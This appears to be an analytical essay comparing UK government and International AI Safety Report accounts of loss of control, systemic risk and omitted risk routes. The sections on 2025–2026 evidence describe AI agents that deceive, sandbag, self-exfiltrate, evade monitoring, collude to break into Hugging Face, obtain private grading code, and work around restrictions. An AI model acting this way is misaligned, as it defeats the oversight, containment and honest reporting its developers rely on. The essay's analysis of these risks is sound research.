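One reason to call loss of control a malfunction is that people decide what a machine is for. A thermostat wired backwards will heat a room efficiently on a hot day, but its owner will still call it faulty. Training can go wrong in a similar way. In an experiment that Bengio describes, researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin in a video game. At first the coin was always in the same place, so the system learned to go there. When the researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still find its way around the game well, but it wasn't doing what the researchers wanted. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation,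 because the system learned the wrong general rule from its training.

A wrong goal can also have the same cause as an everyday error. Goal misspecification is a mismatch between the objective a system receives and what its developers want. In one study, people with little time rated an AI system's summaries of texts, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but increasingly false, with invented quotations that the raters believed were real. An alignment researcher would call this misalignment, though a reader would call it a reliability problem. The UK government had similarly called discrimination a kind of alignment problem.

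Improving a machine makes most faults less dangerous, but it makes a wrong goal more dangerous. In a hypothetical ten-step task that one mistake would ruin, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. This improvement cuts the failure rate on useful work from 65% to 10%, but it also makes a ten-step plan to disable the company's monitoring more than twice as likely to succeed. An official who treats both problems as unreliability might fund work that fixes ordinary faults but makes wrong goals more dangerous.

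An ordinary fault, such as bad brakes in a car, also shows up the same way in a test as in normal use. A misaligned AI system may not. Bengio uses the term "deceptive alignment" for misalignment that is hard to detect because the system at first appears to behave well. He compares it to a dog that has learned to stay off the sofa only when its owner is at home. If a system can tell that someone is testing it, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

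It is also unclear whose intentions count. Bengio defines misalignment as a tendency to act against human intentions or values, which may be those of developers, operators, users, particular communities or society as a whole. If the sales managers are happy for the agent to lie, it does what its users want but harms everyone else. When discussing loss of control, he therefore limits misalignment to systems that act against the intentions of both their developers and their users.

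These objections show that a wrong goal is an unusual malfunction, but it still meets the Report's definition because nobody intended the harm. The definition fits the other forms of loss of control much less well. Bengio calls loss of control "active" when AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, and "passive" when people delegate decisions and stop overseeing them.

| Form | Invented example | Is it a malfunction by the Report's definition? |
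|---|---|---|
| Active and unintended | A trading agent copies itself to avoid shutdown, though nobody wanted it to | Yes |
| Active and deliberate | A fanatic orders an agent to copy itself and ignore all later orders | No, because its user intended the result |
| Passive | A ministry relies on an accurate program until nobody can check or replace it | No, if the program works as intended |

Only one of the three forms clearly belongs under the heading. Researchers have discussed that form the most, which may be why few people noticed that the other two fit poorly.

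### Two factors, two questions, three conditions

All four texts argue that several things must come together before people lose control, but they divide the argument differently.

| | UK paper | Interim Report | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | None, only two contributing factors | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain some AI agents, even if they clearly cause harm | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | The same, but regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" |
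| People hand over control | First of the two factors | A condition that raises the risk | "Passive" form, one paragraph | "Passive" form, one footnote |
| Why a system would undermine control | Disposition | Gaming of objectives, possible power-seeking | Use of capabilities | Harmful propensity |
| What it would need to be able to do | Succeed despite countermeasures | Hack, persuade, replicate and automate AI research | A combination of ten capabilities | A combination of capabilities, seven of them listed |
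| Where it would have to operate | In control of military or financial systems, for example, if the result is to be catastrophic | In increasingly critical roles | Depends on context and safeguards | A separate condition |

The UK government first described how people could lose control of AI through their own decisions to use it, even if the AI never resisted them. It wrote that organisations were already deploying misaligned systems, such as recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. Organisations kept using them because the systems often did at least as well as people, or cost less. This incentive would grow as AI became more capable. Once production depended on AI, restoring human control would become more expensive, and removing a system from a process that nobody fully understood might be risky. AI could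 then steer society against its own long-term interests without any developer intending it. Even if many people noticed, they might be unable to stop it, which the government compared to climate change.

The second factor does require one. An AI system would need a disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed when people tried to prevent it. Where the disposition came from unintended goals, and not from a malicious person's instructions, the government reasoned as follows:

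1. Nobody knows how to make sure that an advanced system has only the goals its developers intend.
2. Researchers have already seen systems pursue unintended goals in the laboratory.
3. Many such goals would be easier to reach with less human control.
4. Future systems may consistently do what advances their goals.
5. Such a system might therefore act to reduce human control without instruction.

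The government found early signs of manipulation and hacking capabilities, and some progress on tasks a system would need to perform to replicate itself. In one study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a language model whose output favored one view, and afterwards they agreed with that view considerably more often. The government judged that existing capabilities were not sufficient to pose significant risks.

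The UK paper also connected the two factors. If people have already handed over much of their control, an AI system can more easily take the rest. This connection is useful because a measure against dependence, such as keeping staff who can do the work without AI, also helps against a system that actively resists human control.

In the 2025 Report, Bengio reverses the order of the second argument and asks first whether future systems will be able to undermine control, then whether they would do so. He lists ten relevant capabilities, including deception, persuasion, replication and the development of other AI systems. Researchers from leading AI companies proposed many of them. Nobody knows which combination would be enough to undermine control, and better oversight could raise the level required. Bengio thinks sufficient capabilities cannot be ruled out within several years if AI progress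 is extremely rapid, but he considers them unlikely in that time otherwise.

He finds the evidence on the second question mixed. As tasks become more complex, people will find it harder to judge whether a system has done them properly, and more capable systems seem better at exploiting mistakes in the feedback they receive. But training on human feedback has greatly reduced some kinds of misalignment, such as unwanted offensive answers, and AI can help people give better feedback. There is also a mathematical argument, which Stuart Russell illustrated with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody can interfere, so a system with the wrong goal has a reason to avoid interference. This supports the third step of the UK government's argument, but gives little indication of how often training produces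 wrong goals.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added a third condition, the environment where people deploy the system. This includes how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing might be able to set up new servers or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), while a customer service chatbot could not. The addition is an improvement because developers can't yet inspect a model's goals reliably, but a company can decide not to connect the model to a power grid. Bengio and colleagues add that competition may push companies to deploy systems in risky environments anyway.

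### How the passive form shrank

The possibility that people might give up control to AI made up half of the UK paper's account of loss of control in 2023, but was reduced to a footnote in 2026. In the Interim Report, Bengio still mentioned "pressures to delegate decisions" in his summary of how society might lose control. In the 2025 Report, he called this passive loss of control and gave it a paragraph. It could happen because decisions become too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee, or because people trust a system so much that they stop checking it, as experiments on "automation bias" have found people tend to do. He then focused on "more commonly discussed" scenarios instead.

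Bengio cites Russell's book *Human Compatible* and the 2023 taxonomy by Critch and Russell when he describes the passive form of loss of control, much as the UK government had cited Christiano and Critch. Both documents therefore took the idea from the researchers' literature.

Limited discussion among researchers is a weak reason to give a scenario less space, because the same section of the 2025 Report ends by observing that passive scenarios have "received particularly limited study". A report can only summarise research that exists. But a minister could easily take the amount of space as a measure of the danger, and a funder who did so would leave these scenarios understudied. In the 2026 footnote, Bengio and colleagues refer readers to the section on human autonomy, which they say only partly discusses "similar scenarios".

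### Which qualifications report disagreement

The UK government qualified its account of loss of control at least seven times in a few pages, calling the risk contested, controversial, and finally "hypothetical and hotly disputed". It mentioned expert disagreement about biosecurity once in the section on dual-use science. The Report added its own qualifications, some more informative than others.

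| Text | Qualification | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| UK paper | Experts disagree on how likely AI is to take control, and those who think it likely disagree on when | Reports a disagreement |
| UK paper | "Hypothetical and hotly disputed" | Weakens the claim |
| Interim Report | A well-known statement on extinction does not mention loss of control | Corrects a possible misreading |
| Interim Report | Expert opinion cannot replace research | Limits the weight of all opinions |
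| 2025 Report | Experts consider the risk implausible, likely, or modest but severe | Reports a disagreement |
| 2025 Report | The consequences need not be catastrophic | Separates two questions |
| 2025 Report | Routes to catastrophe exist only "in broad strokes" | Describes the state of research |
| 2026 Report | Experts consider the risk implausible, or likely enough to merit attention | Merges two views |

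The UK government's phrase "hypothetical and hotly disputed" adds nothing to the earlier remarks about disagreement. Any catastrophe that hasn't happened is hypothetical, including an epidemic that a terrorist starts with the help of AI, but the government didn't describe that risk as hypothetical. Because the phrase ends the section, it gives readers the impression that the sceptics have the better case, which the preceding paragraphs don't establish. The government had also written that many experts considered a permanent and catastrophic loss of control "a real possibility", and had named Hinton and Bengio among those concerned.

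The three-way split is more informative, though its groups can overlap somewhat. People in the third group might agree with a sceptic about the odds but disagree about what to do, because they give more weight to the severity of the outcome. In the Interim Report, Bengio described this group as seeing "low-likelihood risks", which he changed to "modest-likelihood risk" in the 2025 Report. The new wording makes the middle position slightly stronger, but Bengio doesn't say whether the experts had changed their minds.

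The 2026 summary no longer mentions experts who think loss of control is likely. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others view them as "sufficiently likely" to deserve attention because of their severity. The second group could include both an expert who puts the chance at 3% and one who puts it at 60%, although they would presumably give a government very different advice. The change softens the claim, though it appears only to simplify it. But the new edition explains the dispute more fully. It attributes the disagreement to different expectations about capabilities, behaviour and deployment, and gives the sceptics' reasons, which are that AI may never become capable enough or that monitoring may catch dangerous behaviour in time. It cites four works for these views, whereas the UK government had relied on one opinion article.

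Several hundred AI researchers and company leaders had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction that Sunak also quoted, and the UK government used it as evidence that experts feared losing control. Bengio was more careful in the Interim Report, noting that the statement did not explicitly refer to loss of control. In the 2025 Report he dropped this qualification and wrote that loss of control was "among the concerns" that led people to sign. That may well be true of many signatories, but someone who worried only about engineered diseases could also have signed the statement.

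The consequences of losing control need not be catastrophic. Bengio compares AI systems that have escaped control to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because unlike an ordinary virus, an AI system might make new plans when people try to remove it.

### Routes "in broad strokes"

According to Bengio, researchers have described the paths from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". He cites four works for this:

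- *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), an article in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton and many others;
- *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) by Kasirzadeh, on sudden and gradual catastrophes;
- *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside;
- *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Hendrycks alone.

Some of the people responsible for the remark about the catalogues were describing the limits of their own research. Bengio is the first author of the first work, and his co-authors include the Report's scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, and several of its senior advisers. Mazeika belonged to the writing group.

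Whether the remark is fair depends on what "broad strokes" means. Carlsmith's six premises and Critch's production web are fairly detailed, though neither work is among the four. In January 2025, researchers lacked evidence that the later steps would happen. Nobody had measured how a system that escapes control would disempower a country, let alone humanity. Bengio asks for "threat analysis" of the capabilities a system would need, which would be more useful to a government than more stories.

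### The 2025 finding and the events of 2026

The firmest statement in the 2025 Report's section on loss of control is that existing AI systems "are not capable of undermining human control." Bengio writes that experts agreed on this. But there were already signs of change. Before OpenAI released its model o1, it tested the model, or had others test it, for all ten capabilities on Bengio's list. One outside organisation found that o1 had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", meaning achieving goals by evading human oversight.

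A year later, Bengio and colleagues could cite many more experiments. One model, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. Some models scored lower than usual on ability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Another model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to new servers. When researchers penalised such behaviour, the model sometimes evaded the monitoring instead.

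An obvious weakness of these experiments is that the researchers designed the situations to bring the behaviour out. Even then, the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Bengio and colleagues concluded that systems still lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. But the length of task that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the Report's evidence stops before December 2025. At that rate, the length would double again by July 2026.

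That month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that some 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have wanted to find out how the test was scored more than to steal the answers. According to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), on 19 July five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers. They changed the evaluation's settings and obtained its private grading code.

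These events don't show that the 2025 finding was wrong about the systems of late 2024, but it doesn't hold for AI in 2026. The agents got past OpenAI's containment measures, and they did so outside the kind of simulation that the earlier evidence came from. In the entry on reliability, Bengio and colleagues had mentioned fears that groups of agents might collude, but had found that "empirical evidence remains limited". Hundreds of agents have since joined one attack, which is a good deal of evidence of collusion.

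The agents in these events apparently pursued something close to what their training rewarded, a good result in a test, by means that nobody wanted. This is a malfunction by the Report's definition, and it resembles the false summaries that impressed hurried raters. But the damage depended on how well the agents worked, since less reliable ones would probably not have got into Hugging Face.

The attack was still not a loss of control in the Report's sense, which requires AI systems to be outside anyone's control with no clear path back. OpenAI had a path back, since it could investigate the attack afterwards and call it a "warning shot". The 2026 edition's new wording, that regaining control must be "extremely costly or impossible", makes clear that the definition includes a case in which everyone knows how to stop a system but could do so only by, say, shutting down the banks. The definition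 still doesn't specify how costly regaining control must be, how long control must be lost, or whether losing control of one company's computers is enough. The summary at the front of the same edition keeps the older wording.

Bengio and colleagues also separate loss of control from today's unintended behaviour, which they discuss under reliability. The break-in does not fit well under either entry, because it was far more organised than a chatbot's false answer and OpenAI could recover from it. A definition with degrees, based on how much control people lose and for how long, would cover such a case. It would also let governments require reports of small losses of control without first agreeing on whether an irreversible one is possible.

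Smaller incidents would test such a scale too. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is easier than finding out what goals its models have.

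## Systemic risk

Systemic risk, the third category in the International AI Safety Report, means broad social harm from the widespread use of AI. It differs from structural risk, a term that researchers such as Zwetsloot and Dafoe use for situations that push people towards harm. In Bengio's 2025 report, the systemic category includes labour markets, the global divide in research and development (R&D), market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy and copyright.

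"Structural" describes the cause of a harm and "systemic" describes its spread, so a case can be one without being the other. If a company skips a security check to beat a rival to market, and a thief then steals its model and uses it to attack a hospital, competition helped to cause the attack, but the Report would class it as malicious use. Translators all over the world may lose work because AI translates well and costs little. The Report would class that as a systemic risk even if no developer neglected safety. The researchers' structural routes therefore fall mostly outside the systemic category.

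### How competition can erode safety

An example with invented numbers shows how a structural route works. Two equally good developers can each release a model now or spend six months testing it first. If both make the same choice, they split a market worth $10 billion in profit. If only one skips the tests, it releases first and takes the whole market. An untested model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs $40 billion, of which the developer pays $2 billion and the public pays the rest. Skipping the tests therefore costs a developer $0.2 billion on average.

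| Developer's choice | Expected profit if the rival tests | Expected profit if the rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test | $5 billion | $0 |
| Skip the tests | $9.8 billion | $4.8 billion |

Each developer earns more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. So both skip them, and both earn less than if they had both tested. The expected cost of accidents is $8 billion. Nobody intended this outcome, and replacing either chief executive would probably not change it.

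Testing would be the better choice, whatever the rival does, if developers had to pay for the whole accident and the first to release took a smaller share of the earnings. Neither change would be enough alone. If developers paid for the whole accident, skipping the tests would cost them $4 billion on average, but a developer that skipped them while its rival tested would still earn $6 billion, against $5 billion if both tested. If instead the first to release took only $6 billion and left its rival $4 billion, skipping would still be more profitable as long as the public bore most of the damage.

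The 2025 Report describes both problems. Developers do not bear many of the costs of their mistakes, and the market may reward the winner far more than anyone else because a model is expensive to train but cheap to run. GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million to train, while answering a query probably costs a few cents, so whoever leads can serve a huge market quickly. But the report acknowledges that nobody has directly studied how competition affects safety spending in the AI industry. The evidence comes from economic theory and from other industries, such as early commercial aviation, in which some airlines skimped on safety to keep fares low. The report also mentions an incentive to be careful, since a company that releases a dangerous model may lose its users' trust.

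### From risk factor to challenge

In October 2023, the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* included competition under one of its cross-cutting risk factors, the lack of incentives to invest in safety. The government compared AI developers to companies that emit carbon without paying for all the damage. It also saw a collective action problem among countries, and the paper's footnotes cite research that models AI development as a race. One footnote quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be the project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise is one developer's attempt to leave the race on its own, which the government thought would be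 difficult.

| Text | Status of competition | Between companies | Between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK paper | Risk factor | A possible "race to the bottom" on safety | Collective action problems; "geopolitical incentives" to hand decisions to AI |
| Declaration | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 2025 Report | Challenge for risk management | Cutting corners may win the market | Governments may do less about risk if they fear falling behind |
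| 2026 Report | Challenge for risk management, among "market failures" | Extra testing may cost market share | Countries may avoid measures that slow them down if others seem unlikely to match them |

Reclassifying a "risk factor" as a "challenge" suggests different remedies, though the two categories overlap a good deal. A risk factor makes a disaster more likely, while a challenge for risk management makes one harder to prevent. An official who regards competition as a cause will ask how to reduce it, perhaps through common testing rules or an agreement between governments. An official who regards it as an obstacle may accept it and look for safety measures that companies can afford to keep while competing.

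Competition is not itself a harm, which is a good reason not to list it as a risk. Rivals can compete hard without hurting anyone, and their customers usually benefit. The UK government also worried about too little competition, because its next risk factor was the concentration of market power. The remedies for these two problems can conflict. Helping new companies enter the market would weaken the leaders but might intensify the race, whereas a monopoly would end the race and leave one company with all the power.

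The disadvantage is that nobody has to assess the cause. The 2025 Report gives a range of expert opinion on how likely loss of control is, but nothing comparable for a reckless race. Yet Bengio writes in the section on loss of control that competitive pressures "may partly determine" that risk. If avoiding loss of control takes a lot of safety work, an intense race lowers the chance that companies or countries will do enough. Competition may also lead them to delegate more decisions to AI than they otherwise would, which is how passive loss of control can begin. A minister who asks only for the list of risks will see loss of control but won't see competition, one of the main things that could cause it.

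In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added that several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures. If they all kept to these measures, none would gain by skipping a test. But there is little evidence of how well the measures work in the long run, and in the example above, each developer would do better by breaking the agreement.

### Which systemic risks could become catastrophes

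Bengio notes that AI could cause a catastrophe without any loss of control, and refers readers to the sections on malicious use and on market concentration. No other systemic risk gets such a reference. Put together from different parts of the 2025 Report, the route from concentration to catastrophe has roughly these steps:

1. Developing a leading model costs up to hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few companies can do it.
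2. Their lead grows, because they can spread the cost over more users and train new models on those users' data.
3. Banks, hospitals and government agencies come to rely on the same few models.
4. A bug in one of these models, or an attacker who finds a weakness in it, disrupts many organisations at once.
5. The failures spread between sectors faster than people can restore services.

The evidence is best for the early steps. Three companies, for example, control 67% of the world's cloud computing services. For the fourth step, Bengio cites scenarios that other researchers have proposed. The fifth is mostly unknown because researchers have no established way to model how failures would spread, so no one can say whether the result would be a brief disruption to banks or a collapse of the food supply. The British government's scientists had described a similar pathway in Annex A, but theirs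 began with competition, and they called it a possible route to existential catastrophe.

Concentration could also lead to catastrophe without any technical failure. Bengio warns that a few companies or governments could use AI for "manipulation, persuasion, censorship and control". If they made their control permanent, the result could be an existential catastrophe, but he does not explain how they would make it permanent. In a later chapter, he says that governments may rescue an AI company on which critical sectors depend. A company that expects this has less reason to be careful, although the evidence from other industries is mixed.

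Job losses could do catastrophic harm more slowly. Bengio cites research suggesting that involuntary job loss raises a person's risk of dying by 50–100% in the first year and by 10–15% a year for the next 20 years. If AI displaced 100 million workers, 0.4% of whom would have died each year anyway (both numbers are invented), there would be 200,000 to 400,000 additional deaths in the first year and another 800,000 to 1.2 million over the next 20. To reach the ten million deaths in Sotala's definition of a catastrophe, AI would have to displace between about 600 million and a billion workers. The calculation is very rough, since earlier studies looked at people who lost their jobs while most others kept theirs. Mass unemployment might be worse for each worker, or governments might respond with generous support.

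Job losses could also weaken workers' political influence. Workers' share of global income fell by about six percentage points between 1980 and 2022, and Bengio expects automation by AI to reduce it further. People whose labour nobody needs may lose the ability to strike and much of their importance as taxpayers, giving governments and companies less reason to listen to them. The 2025 Report covers the economic part of this argument, under inequality, but not the political part.

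The other four entries look less like routes of their own:

- **The R&D divide** makes poorer countries dependent on a few richer ones. American organisations developed 56% of notable general-purpose models in 2023. Ten thousand leading AI chips would have cost $200–300 million at the prices of late 2024, which few poor countries could afford. This dependence strengthens the route through market concentration.
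- **Environmental harm** was still modest at the time. Data centres and data transmission produced about 1% of energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, and AI used 10–28% of data centres' energy capacity. AI's share of emissions was therefore probably below 0.3%, although it was growing fast.
- **Privacy violations** linked to general-purpose AI were not widespread, as far as researchers could tell. Better surveillance would mainly help someone who was already trying to seize or keep power.
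- **Copyright disputes** have led companies to share less about their training data, which makes safety research by outsiders harder. In this respect, copyright acts more like a risk factor than a risk.

The entry on the R&D divide also includes harm to workers in low- and middle-income countries who label training data, often under precarious conditions. Some suffer post-traumatic stress from the graphic material they have to view. This harm barely fits Bengio's definition because it comes from the development of AI rather than its widespread use.

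### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Bengio points out that the EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from the Report. In the Act, the term refers to general-purpose models with a high impact on society, which regulators identify by criteria such as the computing power used in training and the number of users. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the Act's systemic risks as those from models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". The Report's term thus depends on how widely society uses AI, while the Act's depends on how powerful or influential a particular model is.

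| Invented case | In the Report | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist starts an epidemic with help from one of the most capable models | Malicious use | Systemic risk |
| One of the most capable models escapes everyone's control | Malfunction | Systemic risk |
| Employers replace translators with hundreds of small models, none of which has much impact alone | Systemic risk | Not a systemic risk |
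| Hospitals across Europe rely on the same leading model, and it fails | Systemic risk | Systemic risk |

The difference could easily mislead people who work with both texts. A company lawyer who used the Report's chapter as a guide to the Act would prepare for job losses and copyright claims but overlook the epidemic. (The EU's Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the Act, has its own list.) An EU official who saw only two entries under systemic risks in the 2026 Report might conclude that it identifies few large-scale dangers, when most of them are under the other two headings.

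Both editions include notes to warn readers about the difference, but a different name would have avoided the problem. In 2023, the UK government had used "societal harms" for a similar group, which does not suggest a legal test.

### The restriction to "emerging risks"

After what the foreword calls extensive consultation, Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 Report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped the previous edition's sections on six topics: bias, the R&D divide, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy and copyright. A footnote gives four of these as examples of what the previous edition had covered, but does not mention the R&D divide or market concentration. In another foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that the new edition reviews "concentration of power", but it has no section on that subject.

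Parts of the R&D divide remain in the entry on labour markets, which is more about who uses AI than who builds it. More than half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI, compared with under 10% in many poorer countries. One study estimates that AI could add more than twice as much to economic growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones.

Labour is the only topic that appears both among the UK paper's societal harms and under systemic risks in the Interim, 2025 and 2026 Reports. The 2026 Report softened the topic's title slightly, from "labour market risks" to "labour market impacts", and the mixed new evidence justified the change. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. Other research found that employment had fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers in the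 same occupations kept their jobs or gained new ones. But a risk can exist before any harm occurs, and some economists still expected AI to reduce wages and employment severely if it came to outperform people at nearly everything.

Bengio and colleagues support the narrower scope by quoting the Declaration's statement that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". They note that the governments at Bletchley also recognised broader impacts, such as those on human rights, fairness and privacy. For these, they refer to other assessments, including the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the Report is meant to complement.

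### Human autonomy

The category's one new entry is about autonomy, people's ability to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them. Bengio and colleagues distinguish authenticity, having motives that are really one's own, from agency, being able to act on those motives. Both require competence, such as the ability to understand a situation and make a plan.

The evidence ranges from controlled experiments to simple correlations. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to find tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after they began using it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A study of 666 people found that those who used AI more reported less critical thinking, but this could also be because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more.

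The entry also covers companion apps, some of which have tens of millions of users. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which is about a million of its roughly 700 million users. Some studies link heavy use of companions with loneliness, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect.

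Earlier texts classified some of this material differently. The UK government had listed "degradation of the information environment" as its first societal harm, including falsehoods that people unknowingly spread. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues discussed similar problems under autonomy, because people need accurate information to make their own decisions.

The section on autonomy also describes a possible route to large-scale harm. People who lose practice at making decisions may become worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors, and institutions may then become less accountable. Small losses could build up across the economy and politics until they cross some threshold. Bengio and colleagues call these possibilities "highly speculative". The idea resembles Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" existential risk. It is also the closest the 2026 category comes to a structural route, although it starts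 with people's habits rather than a race between companies.

### The case for and against the narrower scope

The strongest support for the change comes from a different passage of the Declaration than the one Bengio and colleagues quote. In the text on the UK government's website, the countries promise to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks "in the context of a wider global approach" to AI's impact on society. They evidently did not expect one report to cover everything. Regulators also have decades of experience with privacy and copyright, but few officials know how to judge whether a model could escape human control. Bengio and colleagues argue that a careful review is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. A UN panel is working on the wider effects, so a second long chapter on them might add little.

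But the Declaration does not support the 2026 Report's particular selection of topics. The Report has sections on jobs and human autonomy, but the Declaration's paragraph on frontier AI mentions neither. Privacy and bias do appear in the Declaration, in its paragraph on everyday harms, but have no sections in the Report.

The definition of emerging risks does not explain the selection either. Voice-cloning fraud stayed in, although it is already well documented and does not require the most capable models. Companion apps also stayed in, although their effects probably depend more on their design than on how advanced the underlying model is. Market concentration, by contrast, comes directly from the cost of frontier models. Bengio and colleagues report that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, but they use the figure to explain why outsiders cannot check developers' work.

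Referring a topic to another body also works only if that body takes it up and the same people read both reports. Judging by Vaishnaw's foreword, India and the Global South might lose most if this doesn't happen. He writes that AI safety is closely tied to inclusion for them, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. The 2025 Report had discussed such access at length under the R&D divide.

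Dropping copyright and the environment is easy to defend, since neither is likely to lead to catastrophe and other institutions already study both. The case for dropping market concentration is much weaker, because it was the only systemic risk that Bengio had linked to catastrophe a year earlier, and a leading model failing in thousands of organisations at once is a risk from frontier AI under almost any definition.

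## Routes the official documents left out

Market concentration had a heading in 2025 but not in 2026, so readers can spot the change by comparing the two tables of contents. That comparison won't turn up topics that never had a heading. One way to find those is to look up each entry from a researcher's catalogue in the official texts.

The *Overview* by Hendrycks and colleagues is a good list to compare the official texts against because it came out in June 2023, four months before the UK paper, and covers intentional, accidental, structural and technical causes. Its contents list has 17 topics under the four main headings, not counting the pages of suggestions. No official text cites the *Overview* as the source of its headings, so a gap means only that a text lacks a topic, not that somebody removed it. The *Overview* also lacks headings for some topics in the official texts, such as bias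 and copyright.

### Seventeen topics in four texts

A topic counts as present if a text describes the same cause leading to the same kind of harm, under whatever name. The marks are:

- Section: the text treats the topic as a risk, under a heading or in at least a full paragraph.
- Factor: the text treats it as a condition that worsens other risks or makes them harder to manage.
- Mention: the text has a sentence or two on it, a citation, or a statement that it is out of scope.
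- Absent: the text has nothing on it.

The two Reports are far longer than the other texts, so "no entry" replaces "absent" for them. A topic with no entry has no heading of its own and no recognisable place under a related heading, though the Report may still mention it in passing.

| Topic in the *Overview* | UK paper | Declaration | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious use** | | | | |
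| Bioterrorism | Section | Mention | Section | Section |
| Releasing uncontrolled AI agents | Section | Absent | Section | Section |
| Persuasive AI and propaganda | Section | Mention | Section | Section |
| Concentration of power | Factor | Absent | Section | Mention |
| **AI race** | | | | |
| Autonomous weapons | Absent | Absent | Mention | No entry |
| Cyberwarfare | Section | Mention | Section | Section |
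| Automated warfare | Mention | Absent | Mention | No entry |
| Risking extinction to avoid defeat | Factor | Absent | Factor | Factor |
| Economic competition that undercuts safety | Factor | Absent | Factor | Factor |
| Automated economy | Section | Absent | Section | Section |
| Evolutionary pressures that favour selfish AI | Absent | Absent | Mention | No entry |
| **Organisational risks** | | | | |
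| Accidents that are hard to avoid | Factor | Mention | Factor | Factor |
| Weak safety culture | Mention | Absent | No entry | No entry |
| **Rogue AIs** | | | | |
| Proxy gaming (meeting a target but not its purpose) | Factor | Mention | Section | Section |
| Goal drift (goals that change over time) | Absent | Absent | No entry | No entry |
| Power-seeking | Section | Absent | Section | Section |
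| Deception | Mention | Absent | Section | Section |

The Declaration is so short that no topic has its own paragraph. Its phrase "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" could cover all four rogue AI topics. It counts here only once, as a mention of proxy gaming, the topic closest to its wording.

| Mark | UK paper | Declaration | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
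| Section | 6 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| Factor | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Mention | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Absent or no entry | 3 | 12 | 2 | 5 |

Goal drift is the only topic missing from all four texts, but none of them has a section on any organisational risk either. Of the seven topics under the AI race, only cyberwarfare and the automated economy have sections, and these appear under other headings, such as misuse and labour markets. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues consider a failure to stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

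These totals depend partly on how finely the *Overview* divides its subject. If it had treated autonomous weapons and automated warfare as one topic, the 2026 Report would count as having one fewer gap.

Careful readers could disagree about two of the topics, one of which is cyberwarfare. Hendrycks and colleagues describe attacks on power grids and water supplies, which the official texts cover too. But they also argue that if AI helps attackers hide, a country might retaliate against the wrong enemy and widen the conflict. They mention the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which they attribute to the Russian military. The UK government cites an article about a hack of the same grid, but only to show that criminals and others often target energy systems. Someone who thinks cyberwarfare has to involve war would count the three sections as mentions.

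The other is concentration of power, which the UK paper and the 2025 Report discuss mainly in terms of market share, with brief remarks on surveillance and control. Hendrycks and colleagues are mostly concerned with dictatorship. A strict reader would therefore count these discussions as mentions too. Counting both topics this way leaves five sections in the UK paper and seven in each Report, so the number no longer falls between 2025 and 2026.

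### Military escalation

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how an arms race could end in a war that nobody wants. AI speeds up combat until people can no longer follow it, so commanders let machines decide when to retaliate. A single false alarm could then start a "flash war" like the one in Critch's essay. They compare this to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms wiped out a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. Unlike those losses, which were quickly recovered, deaths in a war would be permanent.

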